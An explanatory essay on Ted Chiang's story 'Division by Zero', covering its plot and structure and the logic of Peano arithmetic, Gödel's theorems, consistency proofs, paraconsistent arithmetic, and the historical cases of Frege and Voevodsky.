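# Ted Chiang's "Division by Zero": a proof that arithmetic is inconsistent

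## The story and the mathematics it uses

Ted Chiang's *Division by Zero* (1991) is a science fiction short story about a mathematician, Renee Norwood, who proves that arithmetic contradicts itself and cannot live with the result. Apart from the proof, its world is the ordinary one of a university department, a hospital ward, and a marriage. Renee relies on a system that yields a contradiction, and she has to decide what to believe and do next. Working logicians have faced the same problem, and it can also arise for computer programs that reason by formal proof.

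The story first appeared in *Full Spectrum 3* (Doubleday, 1991), an anthology edited by Lou Aronica, Betsy Mitchell and Amy Stout. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Full Spectrum* entry lists it among the series' notable stories, and the anthology won a Locus Award, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Full Spectrum* page. Most readers found the story later, in Chiang's first collection, *Stories of Your Life and Others* (Tor, 2002). In Vol. 1 Brooklyn's *The Immense, the Mysterious, and “Impossible Observations”* (2016), Chiang recalled that for years so few copies of the collection were on sale that it was effectively out of print, until Small Beer Press reissued it in 2010. The collection's title story was adapted into the film *Arrival*. Starburst reported that a film of "Division by Zero" is also planned, with Henry Dunham to write and direct.

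### What happens

Chiang tells the events out of order. The earliest takes place at a relative's house, where Renee, aged seven, sees that the marble floor tiles form perfect squares: one tile, two rows of two, three rows of three. Each square is bigger than the last by an odd number of tiles, and she can feel that this has to be so. She looks for this sense of rightness in every theorem afterwards, and she cares about it far more than about her later career, in which colleagues compare her to John von Neumann.

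As a professor, Renee develops a new formalism, a notation and set of methods for rewriting systems of axioms. It starts to give ridiculous conclusions and then contradicts itself. Renee assumes she has made a mistake and, for the first time, asks a colleague for help. Peter Fabrisi, who works down the hall, only has to check the mechanical steps, which doesn't require a deep understanding of the formalism. He finds no error, and says that reading it is like watching someone push a single block from a toddler's shape-sorting toy through every hole on the board, with a perfect fit each time. By then Renee has reached the same contradiction by a completely different method. She sends the work to Callahan, a mathematician at Berkeley, who can't find a mistake either and thinks she has discovered something fundamental. Callahan asks about her plans to publish, since other mathematicians will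 surely catch any error the two of them have missed.

Her husband Carl, a biologist, presses her to tell him what is wrong. She takes a blank sheet, draws a line down the middle, and heads one column "1" and the other "2". Under each heading she writes symbols, expands them into long strings, and then shortens the strings line by line until the two columns are identical. She writes an equals sign across the dividing line. She tells him she can do the same for any two numbers.

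Carl's replies are sensible but do not help. He points out that mathematics still works and that science and commerce will not collapse. Renee answers that the mathematics in use is now only a trick, like counting along the knuckles to remember which months have thirty-one days. He suggests that mathematicians once thought imaginary numbers meaningless too. She replies that imaginary numbers added something new, whereas her formalism redefines what was already there. Over the following weeks she loses the ability to distinguish different quantities in her mind. She attempts suicide, and Carl finds her note when he happens to come back to the house for a box of slides. She survives and spends a week in a psychiatric ward, and the story opens on the day she leaves it.

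Carl also attempted suicide, about twenty years earlier, when he was a graduate student. A woman named Laura helped him recover, and ever since he has thought of empathy as the core of his character. He has sat up all night with a suicidal friend. But he cannot empathize with Renee, because he does not understand what drove her to attempt suicide, and he feels only duty toward her. After six years of marriage he no longer loves her, and he plans to leave once she is well, which he regards as a sin he will not be able to forgive in himself. In the last scene Renee thanks him for staying and says that what happened to her was as if a theologian had proved that there was no God. Carl knows precisely what she means, because he has just lost an equally important belief about himself, but he cannot tell her so.

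### The form, and what Chiang has said about it

The story has nine short numbered passages on the history of mathematics. The first explains why nobody can divide by zero. Later ones cover the 362 pages that Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead needed to reach "1 + 1 = 2", David Hilbert's request in 1900 for a proof that arithmetic is consistent, Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 and Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof of 1936. The last two passages are quotations, from Hilbert and from Einstein, on whether mathematics can be certain. An "a" part from Renee's point of view and a "b" part from Carl's follow each of the first eight passages. A single scene headed "9a = 9b" follows the ninth.

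In *Choosing What's Fictionally True*, the philosopher Hannah Kim traces how Renee's and Carl's strands come together. At first they cover the same hours separately or diverge into memories. Carl's part first picks up exactly where Renee's left off at 6b, just after the passage on Gödel. The closing equation then equates two different people whose experiences have the same structure, which is as impossible as 1 = 2. The Astounding Analog Companion's *Summing up Mathematical Science Fiction* (2024) compares the story's arrangement to the lines of a false proof. The comparison fits the layout better than the plot, because a false proof contains a hidden mistake and Renee's proof has none.

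The text strongly suggests that Renee's proof is correct. Some readers have told Kim that they think she is mistaken in believing she has proved 1 = 2. But the story gives two independent routes to the contradiction, and two mathematicians look for an error without finding one. Kim also argues that the story would be weaker if Renee were mistaken. Only Carl would really have lost what he built his identity on, the two halves would no longer match, and "9a = 9b" would be only a flourish. This is a good reason to accept the proof within the story, but it isn't evidence about real arithmetic.

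In the notes to his 2002 collection, Chiang starts from Euler's equation, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, which connects seemingly unrelated numbers. He found its derivation surprising but, once seen, inevitable, and it made him feel in contact with absolute truth. He writes that a proof that mathematics is inconsistent, and its beauty an illusion, would be "one of the worst things you could ever learn". The loss he has in mind is one of beauty and truth, and he does not mention practical consequences such as bridges falling down.

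Chiang told Jeremy Smith, in *The Absence of God* (2002), that in this story and in "Story of Your Life" he used mathematics and science as metaphors for parts of human experience, and that the characters internalise their discoveries because they are so engaged in their work. He is not a mathematician (his degree is in computer science) and was glad to hear that he had not made mathematicians roll their eyes. He also praised Greg Egan's "Luminous", another story about an inconsistency in arithmetic, whose characters have to run for their lives. When Rani Graff (2003), in *Ted Chiang Interview*, asked about common themes, Chiang spoke of testing the strengths and limitations of the senses and of reasoning. Julien Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, named "Division by Zero" when asking what draws him to a topic. Chiang answered that when an idea keeps coming back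 to him, he looks for a philosophical question it might illuminate.

### Arithmetic as a formal system

"Arithmetic as a formal system is inconsistent," Renee tells Carl. The claim is a technical one.

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for manipulating symbols. Its theorems are the strings of symbols that the rules yield from the axioms. A person can check a derivation without knowing what the symbols mean, by checking whether a rule permits each line. This is why Fabrisi can check a proof he does not fully understand.

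Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Timothy Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) sketches it for mathematicians without training in logic. PA's language has the usual logical symbols (and, or, not, for all, there exists, equals), the signs for addition and multiplication, a symbol 0, and a symbol S for "successor", the next number up. The number 1 is S0, and 2 is SS0. Most of the axioms are unsurprising, such as x + y = y + x. It matters for what follows that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors.

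The remaining axioms state the principle of induction. For any property φ that a formula of the language can express,

if φ(0) holds, and if φ(x) always implies φ(Sx), then φ(x) holds for every x.

This is a template that gives one axiom for each formula put in place of φ, so PA has infinitely many axioms. PA is "first-order" because its variables range only over numbers, not over sets of numbers.

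The pattern Renee felt in the marble tiles as a child is a good example of induction. The first n odd numbers add up to n². This is true for n = 0, where there is nothing to add and the total is 0. If it is true for n, it is also true for n + 1, because the next odd number is 2n + 1 and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². By induction it is true for every n, and this is a theorem of PA.

A system is consistent if no sentence and its negation are both provable in it. In classical logic, an inconsistency can't be confined to one pair of theorems, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this principle explosion. If P and not-P are both theorems, then so is any sentence Q, such as "7 is an even number".

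1. P. (A theorem, by assumption.)
2. Not-P. (Also a theorem, by assumption.)
3. P or Q. (From line 1: if P holds, then at least one of P and Q holds.)
4. Q. (From lines 2 and 3: at least one of the two holds, and P does not, so Q does.)

The four lines work for any sentence Q, so the same steps prove "7 is not an even number". An inconsistent system therefore proves every sentence in its language. Chow notes that this gives a second definition of consistency, under which PA is consistent if there is at least one sentence it does not prove.

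### The false proof, and how far 1 = 2 spreads

The title comes from a schoolroom trick. Chiang's second passage gives only the opening and the last line of a well-known "proof" that one equals two. The usual steps between them are these:

1. Let a = 1 and b = 1, so that a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factor both sides: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
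5. Divide both sides by (a − b): a + b = b. This is the illegal step, because a − b is 0.
6. Since b = a, write a for b: 2a = a.
7. Since a = 1: 2 = 1.

With the numbers put in, line 4 reads 2 × 0 = 1 × 0, which is true. Line 5 reads 2 = 1.

Dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the original. The inverse of 4 is ¼. Zero times anything is zero, never 1, so zero has no inverse, as Hillel Wayne points out in *divide by zero*, and a proof that relies on one is invalid. Chiang explains that multiplying by zero should undo a division by zero and give back the original number, but no answer to the division, not even infinity, makes this work.

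When Renee shows Carl her sheet of paper, he naturally guesses that it contains a division by zero. She tells him that it does not. The proof has no illegal operations, badly defined terms, or unstated axioms. She could not have divided by zero in PA anyway, because its language has no division sign. The nearest equivalent would be to misuse the cancellation theorem, which allows one to pass from a × c = b × c to a = b provided that c is not 0. A derivation that ignored the proviso would break a rule at an identifiable line. Once the bad line in the schoolroom proof is found, that proof fails and arithmetic is unharmed. Renee's proof has no bad line, so the fault must lie in the axioms or the rules of logic.

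A single false equation is also enough to ruin all the others. Start from 1 = 2 and subtract 1 from both sides:

0 = 1.

Multiply both sides by any number n:

0 = n.

Every number is equal to 0, and hence every number is equal to every other: 17 = 0 = 5. Fractions and imaginary numbers go the same way, since n can be any of them. Renee's offer to equate any pair Carl cares to pick is therefore no further feat once she has the first pair. (Starburst describes the planned film's professor as discovering that 1 = 0, which is one subtraction away from the equation in the story.)

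This collapse needs only subtraction and multiplication, not explosion, so it would go through even in a logic where contradictions don't prove everything. The contradiction comes from combining "0 = 1" with PA's axioms. On its own, "0 = 1" holds in a coherent but useless arithmetic with exactly one number, which both 0 and 1 name. PA has no minus sign, but its axiom that different numbers have different successors lets us derive 0 = S0 from S0 = SS0. Another axiom says that 0 is not the successor of any number, so "0 is not equal to S0" is also a theorem. From this sentence and its negation, explosion lets us prove every sentence in the language, including those that have nothing to do with 1 and 2.

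### Gödel's theorems and Chiang's wording

The sixth numbered passage brings in Gödel and could easily give the impression that he partly predicted Renee's discovery. Gödel's theorems concern any formal system F, such as PA, whose axioms a computer program could list and which contains enough arithmetic, including some induction.

The first incompleteness theorem is that if F is consistent, then some sentence in the language of F is neither provable nor disprovable in F.

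The second incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, then Con(F), the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "F is consistent", is not provable in F.

(Gödel's original argument for the first theorem needed a condition slightly stronger than consistency for half of its conclusion. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that plain consistency is enough.)

Chiang's version is fair for a short story, but it is imprecise in two places. He calls the sentences of the first theorem "inherently unprovable", but they are unprovable only in the system in question, and another system may well prove them. For example, one could add such a sentence as an axiom, though the theorem would then apply to the enlarged system and supply another unprovable sentence. He also says it is impossible to prove that a result such as 1 = 2 will never turn up. That is impossible within PA, if PA is consistent. Chow points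 out that the consistency of PA has a straightforward proof in ordinary set theory, and Gentzen found a different kind of proof, though whether such proofs should reassure anyone is a separate question.

Chiang's larger omission is the condition "if F is consistent", with which both theorems begin. Objecting to this would be pedantic in most accounts of Gödel, but the condition matters in a story where arithmetic turns out to be inconsistent. The sixth passage is true of arithmetic only if Renee is wrong, because an inconsistent PA proves every sentence. It therefore has no unprovable sentences, and it proves Con(PA). In Renee's world, then, arithmetic does "guarantee" its own consistency, by a proof that anyone could write down in a few lines from her contradiction, but the guarantee is worthless because PA proves false sentences too.

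The theorems don't support Renee either. Kim points out that she cannot prove from the axioms of arithmetic that she is not her own sister, but this does not make it possible that she is. If PA is consistent, we should expect it to be unable to prove its own consistency. Showing that PA is inconsistent requires a finite derivation, from finitely many axioms, of a sentence joined to its own negation. The proof on Renee's sheet of paper, written out in full, would have to be such a derivation.

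## Whether Renee's proof could exist, and whether her despair follows

PA's axioms and rules are fixed, so either a contradiction can be derived from them or it can't. Kim argues that if arithmetic is consistent, it is necessarily consistent, even though it can't prove its own consistency. In that case Renee's achievement is like squaring the circle, in that its description sounds meaningful but nobody could do it. If arithmetic is inconsistent, it always was, and Renee is only the first to notice. So asking whether her proof could exist means asking what reason we have to believe that PA is consistent.

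### Two readings of an impossible event

Kim's essay in *The Philosophy of Ted Chiang* (2025), edited by David Friedell, sets out two readings of the story. Renee either proves that 1 = 2 or only believes she has. A reader might choose the second reading because they can't imagine a mathematical impossibility, or because they can but refuse to.

Kim prefers the first reading for artistic reasons. The second reading spoils the parallel with Carl and makes the narration less trustworthy. Chiang presents Renee as someone who knows things, and not only in mathematics. She knows what to say to the doctors to get herself released, and she knows what Fabrisi will tell her before he speaks. If she is wrong about the most important result of her life, she starts to look like a know-it-all. Kim grants that none of this is conclusive, but she asks readers not to always decide first what is possible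 and then fit the story to it. Chiang's priorities are similar. In his foreword to the volume, quoted in *Book review* (Eagan, 2025), he writes that "art should take priority" where absolute accuracy would interfere with it.

The first reading is also easier to accept than the word "impossible" suggests. The reader has to imagine only a page of symbols on which every step is legal, not one apple that is also two apples. Renee herself says that one and one will always make two on your fingers. Such a page is easy to imagine even if none can exist, just as people can imagine finding a factor of a number that is prime.

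Kim gives two reasons to think real arithmetic is consistent: 1 just doesn't equal 2, and mathematics would hardly be so effective if it contradicted itself. The second reason is weaker. McKubre-Jordens and Weber, in *Paraconsistent Measurement of the Circle*, cite the original infinitesimal calculus as mathematics that remained usable despite a contradiction. Levy (2022), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, rejects arguments from a good track record altogether. Many clever people have used a theory for years without finding a contradiction, but many also failed to refute the negation of Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles did. For Levy, only proof or intuition justifies a mathematical belief. Kim's first reason is an intuition, which leaves proof as the other possible justification.

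### Three proofs that arithmetic is consistent

Chow wrote his survey partly in response to two eminent mathematicians, Vladimir Voevodsky and Edward Nelson, who had publicly doubted that PA is consistent. He describes three main proofs that it is consistent.

The simplest proof that PA is consistent uses the natural numbers themselves. Every axiom of PA is true of them, and the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem of PA is true of them. The numbers can't both have and lack a property, so PA can't prove a contradiction. Mathematicians prove other sets of axioms consistent in the same way, by exhibiting something that satisfies them. The proof assumes that the infinite collection of natural numbers exists and that every formula of PA has a definite meaning when applied to them, however many layers of "for all" and "there exists" it contains. A sceptic can reply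 that computation can't settle some of these formulas, so they may have no definite meaning.

Gentzen's proof is aimed at this sceptic. Gödel's second theorem rules out a consistency proof for PA inside PA or any weaker system. Chow points out that such a proof still doesn't have to use a stronger system, and so assume more than it proves, because a system can be neither weaker nor stronger than PA. Many people overlook this possibility. Gentzen's proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a restricted system that doesn't refer to infinite sets, and one further assumption that PA cannot prove.

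Chow explains the proof as a game between a player and an adversary. The board holds a finite number of sentences, and the player wins when one of them is a true equation or other simple statement that anyone can check by calculation.

- If the player points to a sentence of the form "A or B", the player adds A or B to the board. If it has the form "there exists an x such that...", the player chooses a number for x and adds the result. The player then moves again.
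- If the player points to "A and B" or "for all x...", the adversary makes the choice and the new sentence replaces the old one.

Suppose the board holds "for all x there exists a y such that y = Sx". The adversary picks 5 for x, the player picks 6 for y, and the board then holds "6 = S5", which is true. The player can win no matter which number the adversary picks. Gentzen calls a winning strategy a reduction. The hard part of his proof shows that every axiom of PA has a reduction and that each rule of inference preserves this property, so every theorem has one. The sentence 0 = S0 has none, since it is false and offers no moves, so it is not a theorem and PA is consistent.

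The further assumption guarantees that the games end. As a simpler example, suppose pairs of whole numbers are ranked by the first number and then by the second. From (3, 5) one can go down to (3, 4), or to (2, 1000000). The length of a descent can't be predicted, because the second number can rise to any value whenever the first one drops. But the first number can drop only three times, and between drops the second can only decrease, so every descent ends. Gentzen's proof uses more elaborate rankings of the same kind, called ordinals, which Chow writes as lists of lists, nested to any finite depth. The assumption is that no computer program can print an endless strictly descending series of them. PA can prove this for each depth of nesting separately, but it can't combine the cases into a single general proof.

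In his seventh numbered passage, Chiang dismisses all this in a sentence, writing that Gentzen proved "the obvious by assuming the doubtful". Chow doesn't discuss the line, but his defence of Gentzen answers it. Gentzen's assumption concerns only finite objects, and mathematicians prove it by an induction they consider ordinary. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour used a far stronger induction to prove the Graph Minor Theorem, and nobody seems to have rejected their theorem for that reason. Anyone who rejects Gentzen's assumption may have to reject many routine inductions too. Chow concedes that "finitary" has no exact definition, so people can reasonably argue about whether Gentzen's induction is finitary.

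"Doubtful" is therefore too strong, though "controversial", which Chiang also uses, is fair. The line is also right in that hardly anyone's belief that 1 and 2 are different depends on Gentzen's proof. In a 1976 monograph, also called *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, the logician Robert Meyer ridicules the idea that the reliability of arithmetic rests on such an induction. Gentzen's proof is useful to someone who doubts that complicated sentences about all numbers have a definite meaning but accepts the claim about descents.

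Harvey Friedman's proof is for people who suspect that logicians' systems are artificially strong. It shows that if PA is inconsistent, so is a system made up of weak base axioms and a familiar principle from analysis, the Bolzano–Weierstrass principle for rational numbers. This principle states that any bounded infinite sequence of fractions contains an infinite subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. It is strong enough to yield sets that no computer could list correctly, and Friedman uses these sets to recover the axioms of PA. The proof therefore won't persuade anyone who objects to infinite sets. Friedman announced it on a mailing list and did not formally publish it, but Chow notes that a textbook by Stephen Simpson proves a version with a somewhat stronger base.

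Renee's result would also undermine the assumptions of all three proofs. If PA is inconsistent, then the usual conception of the natural numbers is incoherent, PRA contradicts Gentzen's assumption, and a few weak axioms contradict a theorem that undergraduates learn. Renee tells Carl that she has disproved most of mathematics, and she is hardly exaggerating. Because her result would overturn so much, a mathematician who received her manuscript should first suspect an error in it. Chow concludes that the consistency of PA is a proved theorem by the standards mathematicians apply to everything else, and by those standards Renee's proof could not exist.

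A more cautious person might ask only for an assurance that PA has no *short* contradiction, such as one that fits on a sheet of paper. But Pavel Pudlák and others conjecture that, in systems much weaker than PA, a proof that rules out all contradictions in PA up to a certain length would have to be far longer than that length.

### Renee's argument with Carl

Suppose Renee is right that arithmetic is inconsistent. During the argument with Carl, she concludes that mathematics is meaningless, since she can now write an elegant theorem that means no more than a nonsense equation. After she leaves the hospital, her conclusion is narrower. She had always believed that mathematics was independent of physical things and supplied the categories and relationships we use to understand them. A theory that contradicts itself can't do this, so only the counting of actual objects is left. "Math was empirical,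 no more than that," Chiang writes, and it no longer interests her.

Renee can still count 1 + 3 + 5 marble tiles and get 9, but she no longer has a proof that the pattern continues for every square. She knows only that it holds for the squares someone has checked. Chow describes an imaginary "strict formalist" in much the same position, who can check proofs line by line but refuses to read any meaning into the symbols. For this person, the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational doesn't guarantee that a computer will never find nonzero whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². The formalist can regard the claim that the search will fail only as a well-confirmed theory, like a law of physics.

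Carl tries three times to argue Renee out of her despair. His first point, that mathematics still works, is true, and she doesn't deny it. She wants to know *why* it works, and an inconsistent theory can't explain that, because it proves wrong answers as readily as right ones. But she goes too far when she says that on paper one and one now have infinitely many equally valid answers. Meyer separates arithmetic from the logic people put on top of it. People knew that 5 + 3 = 8 before anyone wrote down axioms, and a contradiction in the axioms is a reason to distrust the axioms.

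Carl's second attempt, the comparison with imaginary numbers, fails because, as Renee says, they only extended arithmetic. In his third, during a later conversation, he compares her to the classical physicists who faced quantum mechanics, a new theory that made no sense even though all the evidence supported it. Renee replies that evidence has nothing to do with it, because her result is a priori, known by reasoning alone. Carl asks whether her reasoning isn't just another kind of evidence. She answers that measuring one and two to be the same is different from intuiting it. She is right that no observation is involved, but Carl's comparison is better than she allows, because physicists who found their theory was wrong replaced it and went on doing physics.

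### Replacing the axioms

Chow also expects mathematicians to do this. He says an inconsistency in PA would leave everyone in Renee's position if mathematics were a single structure on a single foundation, but mathematicians have a range of axiom systems, from very weak ones to set theories far stronger than PA. Logicians would most likely analyse the contradiction and adopt a system that avoids it. Reverse mathematics already studies which theorems need which axioms, so they would have a good idea of what they were giving up.

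Renee also expects her result to force an overhaul of the foundations, but she thinks few people will feel it as she does. She expects most to follow the proof mechanically, as Fabrisi did, and be convinced. She and Chow therefore disagree mainly about what the overhaul would be worth.

That depends on where the fault lies. Meyer, who gave PA a "fighting chance" of being inconsistent, was sure that if it was, induction would be at fault, particularly its assumption that every formula picks out a genuine property of numbers. Mathematicians could then restrict induction to simpler formulas and keep the addition tables. Even the theorem about the tiles would probably survive, since PRA is enough to prove it. The losses would still be serious. Chow notes that one plausible system for "computable mathematics" can't prove the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem or Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. And if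 the contradiction came from the basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, mathematicians would have very little left to work with. Renee insists that her contradiction follows from the axioms as surely as addition does.

### Changing the logic instead

Chow also mentions paraconsistent logics, which don't have the rule of explosion. With such a logic, mathematicians could keep the axioms despite a contradiction. The best-known example for arithmetic is R#, which Meyer (1976), in *Relevant Arithmetic*, built by combining Peano's axioms with a "relevant" logic, in which A implies B only if the two are suitably connected. This logic doesn't allow the last step in the derivation of explosion, which infers Q from "P or Q" and "not-P", so a contradiction about P can't be used in this way to prove an unrelated statement.

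Meyer could also show, by a short finite check, that 0 = 1 is not a theorem of R#. The check uses a model with only two numbers, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, as in the arithmetic of even and odd. The model has three truth values: true, false, and both. The equations 0 = 0 and 1 = 1 count as both, while 0 = 1 is simply false. Every axiom of R# comes out as true or both, and the rules never lead from there to something simply false. Even the axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number passes, although 0 is the successor of 1 in this model, because 0 = 0 is both true and false and so is its negation.

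The same method works for any other false equation. Mortensen (2021), in *A Remark on Relevant Arithmetic*, recalls staring at this claim for days, since 0 = 2 is true when there are only two numbers. Using three numbers makes it false. Similarly, 3 + 6 = 4 × 4 simplifies to 9 = 16, which is false when there are seventeen numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* explains that any contradictions in R# cannot affect a calculation.

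Whether this would help Renee depends on how she reached 1 = 2. If she proved some complicated sentence and its negation, and then used explosion to get the equation, R# blocks the last step and the contradiction stays limited to that sentence. But if she derived 1 = 2 by arithmetic alone, a paraconsistent logic can't contain it, because R#'s own axioms let any equation between neighbouring numbers spread to every other pair, without explosion. Ferguson and Priest (2021), in *Meyer’s Relevant Arithmetic*, quote Meyer's point that identifying 0 with 2 doesn't force anyone to identify 0 with 1, because even and odd remain distinct. If Renee had proved only that 1 = 3, that distinction could have survived.

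In the arithmetic of even and odd, all the usual axioms of PA, including induction, are true in ordinary logic except the axiom that 0 is not a successor. The equation 1 = 2 is false in this arithmetic, since 1 is odd and 2 is even, so no derivation that avoids the axiom about 0 can reach it. Renee's proof therefore can't consist only of replacing equals with equals. At some point she has to use that axiom, the only one that contains a "not", and get from it to a positive equation by a logical step that R# rejects. If she managed without such a step, Meyer's check would also be wrong, even though it involves only two numbers and three truth values, and it is hard to see what anyone could repair after that.

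R# has drawbacks. Friedman and Meyer (2014), in *Whither relevant arithmetic?*, showed that it can't prove everything that PA proves, and the missing theorems include a true statement about quadratic residues. Like PA, R# can't prove its own consistency. Weber (2021), in *Relevant Arithmetic and Mathematical Pluralism*, thinks relevant arithmetic is unlikely to describe how mathematicians have actually worked.

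Other results still hold after the change of logic, but in a weaker form. McKubre-Jordens and Weber reworked Archimedes' proof that a circle has the same area as a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are the circle's radius and circumference. Without assuming consistency, they showed that the two areas differ by less than any positive amount. To conclude that the areas are equal, they had to add an assumption that ordinary logic already provides. They do not suggest that mathematicians who find a contradiction should generally accept it and carry on instead of looking for a consistent theory.

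### What remains of her complaint

New axioms or a new logic would give Renee a working arithmetic again, but her worst trouble is that she has lost confidence in her own judgment. She is infuriated that the contradiction "felt right". Since she was seven, she had relied on this feeling to decide which theorems to believe, and now she has had it about 1 = 2. Chow accepts that every consistency proof has to take something for granted, and in Levy's account intuition supports the starting points. Renee would therefore have to judge any repaired axioms partly by the feeling she no longer trusts.

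This is a better argument than the one she gives Carl, but it doesn't justify despair either. An intuition can fail without discrediting all the others. Levy notes that mathematicians have learned to distrust geometric intuition, and they didn't give up their intuitions about number. Renee's case is harder because her intuition failed on the whole numbers, where most people trust it most. She could still rely less on intuition and more on checking. Fabrisi and Callahan can both do this, and Callahan, who Renee thinks grasps the contradiction as she does, is asking about publication.

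Renee's inability to keep one and two apart in her mind is something that happens to her, not a conclusion from the proof. Kim compares it with another Chiang story, "What's Expected of Us", in which a device demonstrates that nobody has free will. Most people understand the demonstration and carry on, but those who fully take it in lose the ability to live as before. Renee herself thinks of a counterexample to her despair when she asks whether Gödel was suicidal after proving his incompleteness theorem, and she answers that his theorem was beautiful.

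## Two real cases: Frege in 1902 and Nelson in 2011

In June 1902 the German logician Gottlob Frege learned that his formal system for arithmetic was inconsistent, while the second volume of his book on it was at the printer's. In September 2011 Edward Nelson announced that Peano arithmetic (PA) was inconsistent, then withdrew the claim five days later because his argument was flawed. Each man had worked on the foundations of arithmetic for more than twenty years.

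### Russell's letter to Frege

Frege wanted to prove that arithmetic is part of logic, which would show that nobody needs a special intuition of numbers to know that 1 and 2 are different. His *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* ("Basic Laws of Arithmetic"), whose first volume appeared in 1893, starts from a few axioms that he took to be laws of logic, defines the numbers in logical terms, and derives their properties by explicit rules.

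One of the axioms, Basic Law V, concerns the extensions of concepts. The extension of a concept is roughly the class of things that fall under it, and Frege treated it as an object in its own right. Law V states that

the extension of F = the extension of G if and only if exactly the same things are F as are G.

Russell's paradox follows in a few lines. Call a thing R if it is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under. The class of spoons is R, because it is the extension of "spoon" and is not a spoon. R is itself a concept, so it has an extension, r.

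1. Suppose r is R. Then r is the extension of some concept F, and r is not F.
2. But r is also the extension of R. By Law V, the same things are F as are R, so r is not R.
3. The supposition in line 1 therefore refutes itself, and r is not R.
4. But then r is the extension of a concept it does not fall under, namely R. So r is R.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. Every line follows the rules, so the fault must be in the axioms, as it is in Renee's proof.

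In *BR to Gottlob Frege, 16 June 1902*, Russell (1902) told Frege that he agreed with him "in all essentials" and had met a difficulty on "just one point". In a postscript he put the contradiction into the notation of Giuseppe Peano, who had not answered when Russell wrote to him too. Frege replied six days later, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 76734* (2003). As Russell recalled in *My Philosophical Development* (1959), Frege wrote that arithmetic was tottering and that he saw Law V was false. Frege had just enough time to add an appendix to the second volume. In its opening sentence he laments having "one of the foundations of his edifice shaken after the work is finished".

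Renee has to ask Fabrisi and Callahan to look for a mistake because her proof depends on a formalism she has just invented. Russell's argument is short enough that Frege, who knew the system better than anyone, could check it alone.

### What survived of Frege's arithmetic

In the appendix Frege proposed a weaker Law V, under which two concepts have the same extension if and only if they agree about everything except, possibly, that extension itself. This blocks line 2 of the paradox, because F and R still share the extension r but may now disagree about r. Frege wrote the proposal very hurriedly and sent it to Russell in October 1902, according to *Russell to Frege, 24 May 1903*. Russell thought the underlying idea "probably correct" but found it hard to accept, and he later noted that the solution was wrong.

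In May 1938 the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski sketched, on two handwritten pages, a proof of "a = b" in the repaired system. If any a equals any b, there is only one object in the world and 1 = 2, so Frege's repair led to the result on Renee's sheet of paper. *The Ins and Outs of Frege's Way Out* (2006) partly defends the repair, arguing that critics overlooked important details of Frege's notation when they translated the system into modern predicate logic. But few people have tried to build on the repair, and Frege's book already contained a better way to save his arithmetic.

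Frege had used Law V to derive what is now called Hume's principle: the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs can be paired off one to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic, Theorem, and Foundations for Arithmetic* explains that his proofs of the basic laws of arithmetic from Hume's principle make no essential use of Law V. So we can drop Law V, take Hume's principle as an axiom, and keep the rest. Zero is the number of things not identical to themselves, 1 is the number of things identical to 0, and 2 is the number of things identical to 0 or to 1. One object can't be paired off one to one with two objects, so 1 and 2 are different. Logicians call the derivation of the basic laws from Hume's principle Frege's theorem, and they have shown that the new system is consistent if second-order arithmetic (roughly, PA with added variables for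 sets of numbers) is.

This doesn't give Frege everything he wanted, because it is doubtful whether Hume's principle counts as logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstractionism in Mathematics* surveys the attempt by Crispin Wright and Bob Hale to revive his programme using Hume's principle. One difficulty is that the principle has the same form as Law V, so they have to explain why it deserves trust when Law V is contradictory.

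The damage was much smaller than Frege first feared. Russell's paradox refutes an axiom about classes but does not affect PA. Renee's proof would do far more damage, because Hume's principle implies the axioms of PA and so would be inconsistent too.

Russell remembered Frege as so disturbed that he gave up deriving arithmetic from logic and apparently considered his life's work misguided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic After the Paradox* suggests that he gave up his work more slowly and less completely. Frege regularly taught a semester-long course on his logic until he stopped teaching in 1918. Notes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap took in 1910–11 and 1913 contain the old rules of inference and several of the old axioms, but no extensions and no Law V. Frege did eventually abandon the main goal of his career, as Renee does, but he kept the parts of his system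 that the contradiction did not affect. Russell concluded that the trouble lay in logic rather than mathematics and set about reforming logic, which led to the 362 pages that Chiang mentions.

### Voevodsky's doubts

By 2010 few mathematicians worried about the consistency of arithmetic. On 25 September of that year, the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky gave the lecture *What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?* (2010) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Chow reports that Voevodsky discussed two of the standard consistency proofs for PA, found neither convincing, and seriously suspected that someone might find a contradiction.

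The lecture annoyed some of the logicians on the Foundations of Mathematics (FOM) mailing list. Tennant (2011), in *comment on the video of the lecture by Voevodsky at IAS*, complained that a slide misstated Gödel's second theorem. Like Chiang's sixth passage, the slide wrongly ruled out every proof of consistency, not only proofs within the system itself. Ostrum (2011), under the same title, quotes Curtis Franks, who would have understood the conclusion that PA may be inconsistent for all we know, but objected that Voevodsky repeatedly suggested it probably is. The criticism is fair, because Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think PA inconsistent.

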